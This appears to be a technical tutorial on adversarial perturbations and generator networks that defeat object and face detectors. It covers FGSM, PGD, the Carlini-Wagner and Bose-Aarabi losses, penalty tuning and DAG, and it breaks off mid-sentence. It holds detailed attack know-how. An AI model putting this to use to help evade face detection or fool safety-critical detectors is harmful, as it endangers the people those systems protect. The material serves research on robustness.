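# Adversarial Generator Networks for Attacking Object Detectors

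## Object detectors and adversarial perturbations

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("car", "face") and a confidence score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the detector fail. An attacker can compute a new perturbation for every image, or train a second neural network, called an adversarial generator network, that can then turn any image into one that defeats the detector. The detector under attack is called the victim. The original image is x, the perturbation is δ, and the adversarial image is x' = x + δ.

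Faster R-CNN, from 2015, is the detector to understand first. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, list several attacks that exploit its internal structure. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes Faster R-CNN as a leading choice where accuracy matters, such as in autonomous driving and medical imaging.

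### One image through Faster R-CNN

The detector described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first passes an image through a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide across the image). One of the backbones used is VGG-16, a network originally built for classifying whole images. It reduces a photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels to a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Each position holds a vector of numbers that encodes what the image contains around that point.

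A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over this grid. At each position it starts from nine anchors, which are reference boxes with areas of 128², 256² or 512² pixels and proportions of 1:1, 1:2 or 2:1. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any class, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit that object. This produces roughly 20,000 boxes for the photograph.

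Most of these boxes are near-copies of one another. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 50 pixels to the right of the other, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is 1/3. Non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove duplicates. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced Faster R-CNN's ancestor R-CNN, describes the greedy form, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for this first round, which leaves about 2,000 boxes. At test time, they typically pass the best 300 to the second stage as proposals.

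The second stage comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It divides the patch of the feature map under each proposal into a grid of, for instance, 7 by 7 cells and keeps the largest value in each cell, so that a proposal of any size gives an input of the same length. Further layers turn this input into one logit Z for each of K classes and one more for "background", and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A parallel output refines the box with four offsets for each class. The detector then discards boxes below a confidence threshold and runs non-maximum suppression again, this time separately for each class. If thirty proposals around the person were all classified as "person", one box should remain.

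Gradients run backwards through most of this pipeline, from the logits to the pixels, which is useful to an attacker. They also pass through the pooling step, where Girshick's rule sends the gradient to the largest feature in each cell. The clean-up steps at the end either keep or discard each box, so they provide no useful gradient. Attacks therefore generally target the scores that enter those steps.

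### Detectors without proposals

One-stage detectors predict labelled boxes directly from the image. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the YOLO detector, divides the image into a grid and predicts for each cell a few boxes, a confidence for each box and one set of class probabilities. The first version uses a 7 by 7 grid with two boxes per cell, for a total of 98 boxes, according to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023). *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) instead scores 8,732 default boxes, which are similar to anchors, on feature maps of several resolutions. Processing one image at a time, SSD ran at 46 frames per second against 7 for Faster R-CNN, with slightly higher accuracy on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the detection transformer (DETR),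 which also removes anchors and non-maximum suppression. DETR has 100 learned vectors, called object queries, each of which produces either a box with a class or the label "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query and penalizes duplicates, so the network learns to avoid them. DETR matched a strengthened Faster R-CNN on the COCO benchmark, with better results on large objects and worse results on small ones. It needed very long training, but successors such as Deformable DETR have since shortened it, according to *Where, How, and When* (2026).

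Chow and colleagues point out that an attack that manipulates region proposals cannot directly target a one-stage detector, which has none. The same is presumably true of DETR.

### Measuring the damage and the distortion

A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 on PASCAL VOC. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and plotting precision against recall at each threshold gives a curve. Chow and colleagues define average precision as the mean precision at evenly spaced levels of recall along that curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes; COCO also averages over a range of IoU thresholds. A lower mAP under attack means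 a stronger attack, but mAP does not distinguish between missed objects, detections of objects that are not there, and wrong labels.

Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. L0 counts the pixels that change, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. If a perturbation changes four grey pixels by 3, 0, −4 and 0, its L0 norm is 2, its L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its L∞ norm is 4. On real images, a perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. Adding 1 to every value of an 800 by 600 colour image, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, gives an L2 norm of 1,200 and an L∞ norm of 1, with no visible difference. Changing a single value by 200 gives 200 in both norms and leaves a coloured speck. Many attacks set a hard upper limit ε, called the budget, usually on the L∞ norm.

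None of these norms takes account of where in the picture the change falls. The structural similarity score (SSIM) tries to. It compares two images window by window, on mean brightness μ, variance σ² and the covariance σ between them:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}$$

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, and the score for the whole image is the average over the windows. Identical images score 1. If every pixel in a flat grey patch of value 128 is raised by 8, the SSIM is about 0.998 with the customary constants. Raising half the pixels by 8 and lowering the other half by 8 gives the same L2 and L∞ norms, but the SSIM drops to about 0.48. This fits human perception, since grain on a smooth surface is much easier to see than a slight brightening.

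### Perturbing a classifier

The basic techniques come from image classifiers, which give the whole image a single label. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which is high when the output disagrees with the true label y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so as to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

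$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves up or down by ε and the L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε. To push the image towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

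Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs, to argue that such a small step can have a large effect. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, which is large for images, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply.

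Their results support that. On an ImageNet photograph, a step of ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

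FGSM trades strength for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design aims at a fast attack and not at the smallest perturbation, and reports that several smaller steps do better than a single large one. The repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), has the form

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_t} J(\theta, x'_t, y))\right]$$

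with a step size α smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any image that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest one inside it. Under an L∞ budget that is simple clipping: with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value of 100 can reach 108 in four steps, and if a fifth step takes it to 110, the projection sets it back to 108. Because each step uses a fresh gradient, a pixel can also reverse direction when the first guess turns out to be poor. The price is one forward and one backward pass through the network for every step.

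### Why a detector is harder to fool

An attacker has to change only a classifier's single answer, but Faster R-CNN classifies up to 300 proposals per image at test time, and thousands in some configurations. Bose and Aarabi (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* that if an attack deals with only some of the proposals, the detector may still find the object through the others.

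Non-maximum suppression makes this worse for the attacker. It deletes a duplicate box only when a stronger box overlaps it, so once a perturbation pushes the strongest box below the confidence threshold, the next strongest takes its place in the output. Replacements are also plentiful. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels that lie 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, just under the limit of 0.7, so both can pass the first round of suppression and become proposals.

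An attack that is good enough for a classifier may leave a detector nearly unharmed, because the detector can still find an object if one of its proposals survives. Suppose that forty proposals cover a face and that an attack flips each of them to "background" with a probability of 95%. If the failures were independent, all forty would fail together only about 13% of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because all proposals draw on the same feature map and their failures are not independent. With a VGG-16 backbone, each position that the region proposal network examines depends on a patch of the input 228 pixels wide. A single pixel therefore influences some 200 positions on the grid and, with nine anchors at each, around 1,800 candidate boxes, so one well-placed change can lower many scores at once.

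The proposal boxes also depend on the input, as Ren and colleagues note, so a perturbation that defeats the 300 proposals for the original image may cause the detector to generate a somewhat different 300 for the altered image.

The attacker can also choose from more kinds of failure. Chow and colleagues distinguish attacks that make objects vanish, fabricate objects, or leave the boxes in place but change the labels. The requirement that every proposal on an object must fail applies fully to vanishing attacks, but fabricating an object takes only one false box with a high enough score.

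### Access to the victim

FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the victim's loss, which an attacker can compute only with access to the network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. A black-box attacker may make a perturbation for a surrogate, a different model they can access, and hope that it transfers, i.e. that it also fools the victim.

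Bose and Aarabi call their generator attack "semi-whitebox" because it fits neither the white-box nor the black-box definition well. The attacker needs the detector to train the generator, but needs no internal information about the detector to use the generator afterwards. During training, gradients run through the whole detector, as in a white-box attack. A defender who keeps the weights secret from the start therefore blocks both attacks, but withdrawing the weights after the generator is trained stops only attackers who need gradients for each new image.

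That attacker is using the older of two approaches, the per-image attack, which computes new gradients through the detector for every image. Dense Adversary Generation, for example, repeats its steps until it has fooled the detector on every target or reached a maximum number of steps. A learned attack computes gradients only while training a generator G, and then needs one forward pass through G per image. If some proposals are still classified as "face" after ten steps, a per-image attack can take an eleventh, but a learned attack uses G's first output without checking or correcting it.

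## The attack as a constrained optimisation problem

Bose and Aarabi look for the smallest change to an image that makes a face detector miss every face. They write the problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x, x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\delta)=t',\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

L is a distance between the original and the altered image, such as the L2 norm. D is the trained detector, t' is the background class and n is the number of pixel values. The fooling constraint, D(x + δ) = t', is shorthand for requiring the detector to label all N proposals "background". The pixel-range constraint, x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ, only requires the result to be a valid image, with every value between black and white.

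The formulation comes from attacks on classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner credit it to Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples. Chow and colleagues give a more general version for detectors, in which the attacker can choose any incorrect set of detections.

### Replacing the fooling constraint with a penalty

Clipping enforces the pixel-range constraint. The fooling constraint is much harder to handle. Bose and Aarabi point out that it is highly non-linear, since D is a neural network. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that labelling is also non-differentiable, because it picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a proposal has a face logit of 4 and a background logit of 1. Lowering the face logit to 2 is progress, but the label is still "face", so an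 algorithm that uses only labels cannot detect the improvement.

Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the label with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They then drop the constraint and minimise the distance plus c · f(x + δ), where c is a positive constant. They tested seven candidates for f on MNIST and found this one the most effective:

$$f(x') = \left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\right)^+$$

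Here t is the attacker's target label, and (a)⁺, called a hinge, is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. If the strongest competing logit is 2 higher than the target's, f is 2. Once the target has the highest logit, f is 0.

The choice of f affects both the attack's success rate and the size of the perturbation. With targets picked at random, the hinge on logits succeeded on every image with a mean L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers and the one mostly used in earlier attacks, also succeeded on every image, but with a mean distance of 4.35. The same hinge on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range.

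Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by following a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one. The target's logit rises roughly in proportion to distance along this line, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. For one of the weaker candidates, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the attack is therefore about half a million times too large by the end.

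For the detector, Bose and Aarabi sum the hinge over the proposals. With "background" as the target and "face" as the only other class, the loss should be

$$L_G(x,x') = \|x-x'\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Z(x'_i)_{\text{face}} - Z(x'_i)_{\text{background}}\right)^+$$

where λ is the penalty weight. Every proposal that the detector still classes as a face adds its margin to the sum, and every proposal classed as background adds nothing. Bose and Aarabi report that this loss is less sensitive to the choice of λ than the alternatives, which fits Carlini and Wagner's explanation.

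### A reversed sign in the printed loss

The formula in Bose and Aarabi's paper is slightly different. Both the equation for the loss and the pseudocode subtract the face logit from the background logit, and not the other way round. Three proposals are enough to show the effect:

| Logits (face, background) | Label | Intended: (face − background)⁺ | Printed:⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | face | 3 | 0 |
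| 2, 3 | background | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5, 1.2 | face | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.3 | 1 |

The printed version penalises the one proposal already misclassified and ignores the two still classed as faces. Minimising it would push the second proposal back towards "face". Worse, if the detector classes every proposal on an untouched image as a face, both the printed sum and the distance are 0. The total loss is then at its minimum, so a generator that changes nothing is optimal.

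This is almost certainly a misprint. The accompanying text describes a penalty for each target that the detector still correctly classes as a face, and Carlini and Wagner's hinge subtracts the target class's logit from the competing class's. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the same hinge to train AdvGAN, a generator that attacks classifiers, and prints the logits in the right order. The trained face generator also hid nearly all the faces it was tested on, which it could not have learned to do from the printed loss. Anyone who implements the attack from the paper has to swap the two logits.

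Even with the right sign, the sum is only a proxy for the number of faces the detector reports. In a two-class softmax, a detection threshold of 70% corresponds to a logit margin of about 0.85. The proposal with logits 1.5 and 1.2 has a face probability of 57%, so the detector would not report it, although it adds 0.3 to the loss. Equal sums can also produce different numbers of reported faces. One proposal with a margin of 0.9 produces a reported face at 71% confidence, while thirty proposals with margins of 0.03 add up to the same 0.9 and produce none.

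### The effect of λ

The penalty weight λ determines which of several imperfect perturbations minimises the objective, which is the squared norm plus λ times the hinge sum. Suppose perturbation A has a squared norm of 0.5 and leaves the hinge sum of 3.3 from the table. Perturbation B has a squared norm of 2.0 and fools every proposal, so its hinge sum is 0. At λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 for A and 2.0 for B, so minimising it selects A, even though A does not fool every proposal. At λ = 1, the objective is 3.8 for A and still 2.0 for B. The two values are equal at λ = 1.5/3.3, or about 0.45, and B's is lower only when λ is above that.

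The generator can also leave the image unchanged. If the unchanged image has a hinge sum of 10, the objective is 10λ, which is lower than for either A or B whenever λ is below about 0.075. Bose and Aarabi saw this happen at λ = 0.0001, where the adversarial images were nearly identical to the originals and did not fool the detector. At λ = 10, the perturbations were large and easy to see.

That second result is surprising because, in theory, raising λ should never produce a perturbation larger than necessary. The smallest perturbation that fools every proposal has a hinge sum of 0, so its objective value is its squared norm for any λ. The perturbation that minimises the objective cannot have a higher value than that, so its norm cannot be larger either.

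In practice, gradient descent does not find the exact minimum. Carlini and Wagner observed that a large constant c makes the first steps greedy, which means they follow the direction that reduces f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search ends at a worse solution. When they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. A generator probably adds another problem because it uses one set of weights for all images. With a high λ, changing those weights to hide the last few difficult faces lowers the total loss even if it enlarges the perturbation on every other face.

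The values 0.0001 and 10 mean little outside Bose and Aarabi's set-up. Their detector takes colour images of 600 by 800 pixels, or 1.44 million values. Changing each value by one step of an 8-bit image gives a squared norm of about 22 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 1.44 million if they run from 0 to 255. The logits are the same on both scales, so λ must be some 65,000 times higher on the larger scale to keep the same balance. The number of proposals also matters, because the loss sums over them instead of averaging. Bose and Aarabi allow up to 2,000 proposals in training, and a detector limited to 300 would need a higher λ for a similar balance.

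### The smallest perturbation or a fixed budget

Rony and colleagues distinguish between finding the smallest perturbation that fools the model and finding any perturbation that does so within a given distance ε of the original. FGSM and PGD do the latter.

Minimum-perturbation attacks and fixed-budget attacks produce different kinds of results. Suppose three images need L∞ changes of at least 3, 6 and 12 on the 0 to 255 scale. An ideal minimum-perturbation attack returns those three numbers. An ideal attack with a budget of 8 succeeds on two of the three images, and its success rate doesn't show how close it came on the third. Rony and colleagues note that finding the minimum is equivalent to solving the budget problem for every ε, which makes it more general and more difficult.

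An attacker can turn a budget attack into a minimum-perturbation attack by a binary search on ε, but the search adds computation. Rony and colleagues did this with APGD, a refined form of PGD. On ImageNet it took about 6,100 forward passes per image and reached a median L2 distance of 0.34, whereas their own attack reached 0.35 in 1,000 passes.

Papers sometimes describe an attack as one of the two problems but solve the other. Chow and colleagues introduce attacks on detectors as a search for the smallest perturbation, but TOG, their own family of attacks, limits the perturbation's size by projecting it back into a ball of radius ε at every step. Bose and Aarabi's loss has the form of the minimum-perturbation problem, but their generator's output may fail to fool the detector or be larger than necessary. The success rate of such a generator is therefore hard to interpret without the size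 of its perturbations.

### What a fixed weight does not guarantee

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent, in the sense that some c gives both the same optimal solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning relies far too much on fixed weights such as c. Their main mathematical objection is that a non-convex problem may have no weight that works.

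They show this with a small example, in which the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below, say, 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best permitted point is x = π/6, where the sine reaches its limit and the cosine is 0.87. Replacing the limit with a weighted term changes the problem to minimising cos x + c · sin x. The minimum is then at π/2 if c is below 1, which breaks the limit because the sine is 1, and at 0 if c is above 1, where the sine is far below the limit but the cosine is at its highest. No value of c gives π/6, because the sum is a concave curve and so is lowest at an end of the interval.

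This does not refute Carlini and Wagner, because Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only when a constraint is violated, and the hinge is such a penalty. If the added term is c · (sin x − 0.5)⁺, the minimum is at π/6 for every c above √3, or about 1.73. The hinge is zero wherever the constraint holds, so satisfying the constraint by a wider margin does not reduce the penalty further.

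The objection applies fully to the size of the perturbation. The squared norm enters the loss only as a weighted term, and nothing in the loss corresponds to a requirement such as "no pixel may change by more than 8". An attacker with that requirement has to train a generator, measure its output, adjust λ and train again. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, finding a suitable penalty weight by bisection took seven training runs. A constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

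The hinge also leaves the choice of λ unresolved. A sufficiently large λ may exist for an image, but its value is not known in advance and differs between images. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that works for each image. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the optimal weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and models.

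A generator has one λ for its whole training set, but one face might need a λ of at least 5 and another only 0.05. At λ = 1, the loss is lower if the first face stays detected, while the second gets twenty times the weight it needs and may end up with an unnecessarily large perturbation. Training minimises the average loss, which can be low even if a few images fail completely. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that meeting a constraint on the training data does not guarantee meeting it on new data, with or without penalties. This matters more for a generator than for a per-image attack, because a generator is meant to attack images it was not trained on.

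Another weakness is that the hinge stops acting on a proposal once it switches to "background". *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) points out that a penalty and its gradient both vanish as soon as the constraint holds, so the penalty does not act as a barrier when several constraints compete. A detector has hundreds of competing constraints. While the optimiser works on one proposal, the distance term pulls the image back towards the original, and another proposal that has just switched is classified as a face again. Its hinge then switches back on, and the process repeats. As a result, solutions tend to settle with margins near zero.

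Small disturbances can undo an attack that sits on the boundary. One is unavoidable: a saved image stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker has to round. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their attacks, and they propose a repair that changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. A generator has no such repair step, but it can leave a safety margin. The final version of Carlini and Wagner's loss stops falling only when the target's logit leads by a chosen amount κ:

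$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

With κ = 1, a proposal with a face logit of 2 and a background logit of 3 is exactly at the point where the loss becomes flat. Bose and Aarabi's hinge corresponds to κ = 0.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

Instead of fixing the weight in advance, an attacker can adjust it during the optimisation. In the Lagrangian approach that Ramirez and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the weight becomes a multiplier with an update rule of its own:

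$$\lambda_{k+1} = \left[\lambda_k + \eta\,\big(g(x_k) - \text{limit}\big)\right]^+$$

Here g is the constrained quantity and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while g exceeds its limit and falls while g is below it. Between updates, the optimiser takes an ordinary gradient step on the objective with the current multiplier.

Suppose g is the hinge sum, with a limit of 0, and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1. While the optimiser stays at perturbation A, where the sum is 3.3, each update adds 0.33 to λ. After two updates λ is 0.66, above the break-even point of 0.45, so perturbation B now has the lower objective value. At B the hinge sum is 0, so λ stops rising. If g is the raw margin instead, it turns negative once the attack more than satisfies the constraint. λ then falls, and the distance term can shrink the perturbation again.

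Ramirez and colleagues tested the approach on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the six largest overshot, pushing it to 75% or more. With multipliers, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid hit the target. Accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a good fixed weight. The multipliers added about 5% to the computing time per run here and under 2% in the test with sparse networks.

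Multipliers have drawbacks that explain why fixed weights remain common. According to *Constrained Deep Networks*, most work on deep networks avoids them because updating the multipliers can slow stochastic training and worsen its generalisation. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that training can oscillate or diverge, and that small batches of data give a noisy estimate of the violation. On their own cosine example, the plain update does not converge, so they had to damp it. They reply that a fixed penalty leaves the problem just as noisy and non-convex and only moves the difficulty into the choice of weight. They also accept that penalties suit soft preferences. That seems to fit an attacker who wants the perturbation to be as faint as possible, but it does not fit one who has to stay within a stated ε.

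Rony and colleagues apply a damped relative of this idea, the augmented Lagrangian method, to adversarial attacks on classifiers. They add to the distance a penalty function P(y), where y measures how far the attack is from success and is negative once it has succeeded. P has two parameters, a multiplier μ and a steepness ρ. The method sets the next μ to the slope of P at the current y. For their choice of P,

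$$P(y) = \begin{cases}\mu y + \mu\rho y^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2y^3 & \text{if } y\ge 0\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu y}{1-\rho y} & \text{if } y<0\end{cases}$$

With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is about 2.1 at y = 0.5 and about 0.44 at y = −0.5. The weight therefore more than doubles when the attack fails by 0.5, and drops by more than half when it succeeds by 0.5. If repeated steps bring neither success nor a clear improvement, the method also raises ρ.

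Rony and colleagues found that the textbook version was too slow to compete, because it nearly completes a full optimisation before each change of μ. Their attack, called ALMA, updates μ at every step. On its own this made the weight spike, so they replaced each new value with a moving average. On one MNIST digit, averaging lowered the final L2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71. The gain over a fixed penalty with a search for the weight was large on ImageNet, averaged over three versions of the ResNet-50 classifier:

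| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 distance | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 9 × 1,000 steps | 99.8% | 0.57 | 7,248 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 100% | 0.38 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.35 | 1,000 |

ALMA does not outperform other attacks in every setting. On ImageNet, with distance measured by the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes), its 100-step version had a median distance of 19.8, compared with 8.4 for a competing attack called FMN, although FMN failed on about 6% of images.

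ALMA would need changes to train a generator against a face detector. It keeps a separate multiplier for each image it attacks, whereas a generator has to produce good perturbations for images that have no multiplier. One multiplier per proposal would not work either, because the proposals change with the image. A single multiplier on the average hinge sum is feasible, but it would control only the average. ALMA also divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and a detector with only "face" and "background" classes has no third logit.

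### Limiting the size of a generator's output

The size of a perturbation is much easier to control than its effect on the detector. Ramirez and colleagues advise enforcing a constraint directly where its structure allows, for instance by projection or through the design of the output layer. This is possible for a limit on the perturbation's norm, but not for the requirement that the detector classify every proposal as background.

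Some designs use this and some do not. Suppose a generator's raw output for three pixel values is (25, 5, −15) on a scale of 0 to 255, with original values of 100 and an L∞ budget of 10:

| Method | Resulting perturbation | Hard limit on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the squared L2 norm | (25, 5, −15), adds 875 times its weight to the loss | no |
| Hinge above an L2 norm of 20 | (25, 5, −15), adds 9.6 times its weight to the loss | no |
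| Clipping the image to 0–255 | (25, 5, −15) | no |
| Rescaling to the budget | (10, 2, −6) | yes |
| Output layer 10 · tanh(raw/10) | (9.9, 4.6, −9.1) | yes |
| Clipping the perturbation to ±10 | (10, 5, −10) | yes |

Bose and Aarabi use an L2 penalty, as Baluja and Fischer (2017) did earlier in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, which trained generators against classifiers. Baluja and Fischer apply the weight, β, to the distance instead of the fooling term, so a small β has the same effect as a large λ. For their simplest generator on MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.005 and then 0.001 raised the success rate from 69.1% to 84.1% and then 95.9%, but made the digits look less like the originals. At the highest β, the generator never turned a 0 into a 1. The method does not prevent very large perturbations on unusual images. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) criticise it for this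 in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, since such perturbations might be noticeable.

AdvGAN penalises only the part of the norm above a bound c that the user sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\max\left(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\right)$$

The full loss adds this hinge term to a fooling term and to the output of a discriminator, a second network trained to tell altered images from real ones. Xiao and colleagues compared versions of the loss on MNIST, with no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. A plain L2 penalty gave a success rate of 86.2%, the hinge 91.1% and the full loss 98.3%. The hinge probably did better than the plain penalty because it doesn't penalise perturbations smaller than c, so the generator can use the whole allowance, while a plain penalty keeps shrinking perturbations that are already small enough.

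The hinge is still a soft limit, because a generator can exceed c on some images whenever the gain in fooling outweighs the penalty. It also acts on the L2 norm, so it cannot have enforced the limit of 0.3 per pixel, and a separate step must have done so. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) describes the same hinge in AdvGAN as ensuring that the altered images stay imperceptible, but a penalty cannot guarantee this.

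Poursaeed and colleagues take the size out of the loss altogether. Their generator outputs a perturbation and not a finished image, which they say gives better control over its magnitude, and they multiply the output by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right)$$

with p = 2 or p = ∞. They describe the result as having a fixed norm, but the factor is never greater than 1, so an output smaller than ε stays as it is. What they have is an upper limit, and a hard one. They then clip the altered image to the valid range. This cannot break the limit, because the original pixel is already inside the range and clipping can only move the altered value closer to it. Their training loss contains no distance term, so there is no λ to tune between size and fooling.

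The drawback is that nothing pushes the generator to use less than the full budget, even on an image where a fraction of it would be enough. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) notes that Poursaeed and colleagues' loss has no distance term, and includes one in its own. According to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the 2017 paper's attack also rescales its output by at most the permitted norm divided by the actual norm. The rescaling sets a hard upper limit, and the distance term adds some pressure to stay below it.

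A bounded output layer puts a hard limit on the perturbation only if the bound applies to the perturbation itself. Writing the perturbation as ε · tanh(·) keeps every change below ε. Baluja and Fischer instead apply the tanh to the finished image, which keeps pixel values between −1 and 1 but allows a black pixel to turn white. Their formula for generators that produce a perturbation, tanh(x + 𝒢(x)), can also change a pixel when the network 𝒢 outputs 0. For example, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.66, so 𝒢 has to output about 0.3 to leave that pixel unchanged.

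Clipping is the simplest hard limit, but Carlini and Wagner point out that the gradient is zero for any value beyond the clipping point, so gradient descent can get stuck there. In their tests on random targets, clipping pixel values within the loss gave a mean L2 distance of 4.11, compared with 3.47 for a tanh and 3.41 for clipping the image itself after each step. This should be less of a problem for a generator, because all pixels share its weights and the unclipped ones still provide a gradient.

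Bose and Aarabi's pseudocode also clips the pixel values, and this line has its own misprint. It reads min(max(x + δ, 1), −1), which equals −1 for every input because the inner maximum is always at least 1. Every adversarial image would therefore be a uniform blank, and no gradient would reach the generator. The paper's example images show recognisable faces, so the code must have done something else, presumably max(min(x + δ, 1), −1), which limits values to between −1 and 1. The paper's statement of the problem uses a range of 0 to 1 instead, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose one scale before setting λ.

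## Attacks that optimise each image separately

A per-image attack runs the detector again after every step, so the attacker knows which objects the detector still finds and can target them in the next step. The main per-image attacks differ in which detector outputs they try to change and in how they compute each step from the gradient.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. DAG attacks the class logits in the second stage of Faster R-CNN.

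Xie and colleagues begin the attack by raising the detector's first non-maximum suppression threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, which leaves about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. The larger set helps because the altered image may produce new proposals. With 3,000 boxes, any new proposal probably lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked, and the misclassification tends to carry over to it. DAG keeps only the positive boxes, which have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a probability above 0.1 for that object's class.

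Each remaining proposal n has a true label l and receives a wrong label l'. The attack chooses the wrong labels using one random permutation of the classes per image, which maps no class to itself. If the permutation maps "dog" to "train", every dog proposal in the image gets the label "train". Since the classes include "background", each permutation maps one object class to "background", and the attack aims to make the detector miss objects of that class instead of mislabelling them.

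At step m, DAG finds the active set T, which contains the proposals that the detector still labels correctly. It adds up their gradients and takes a step scaled so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5:

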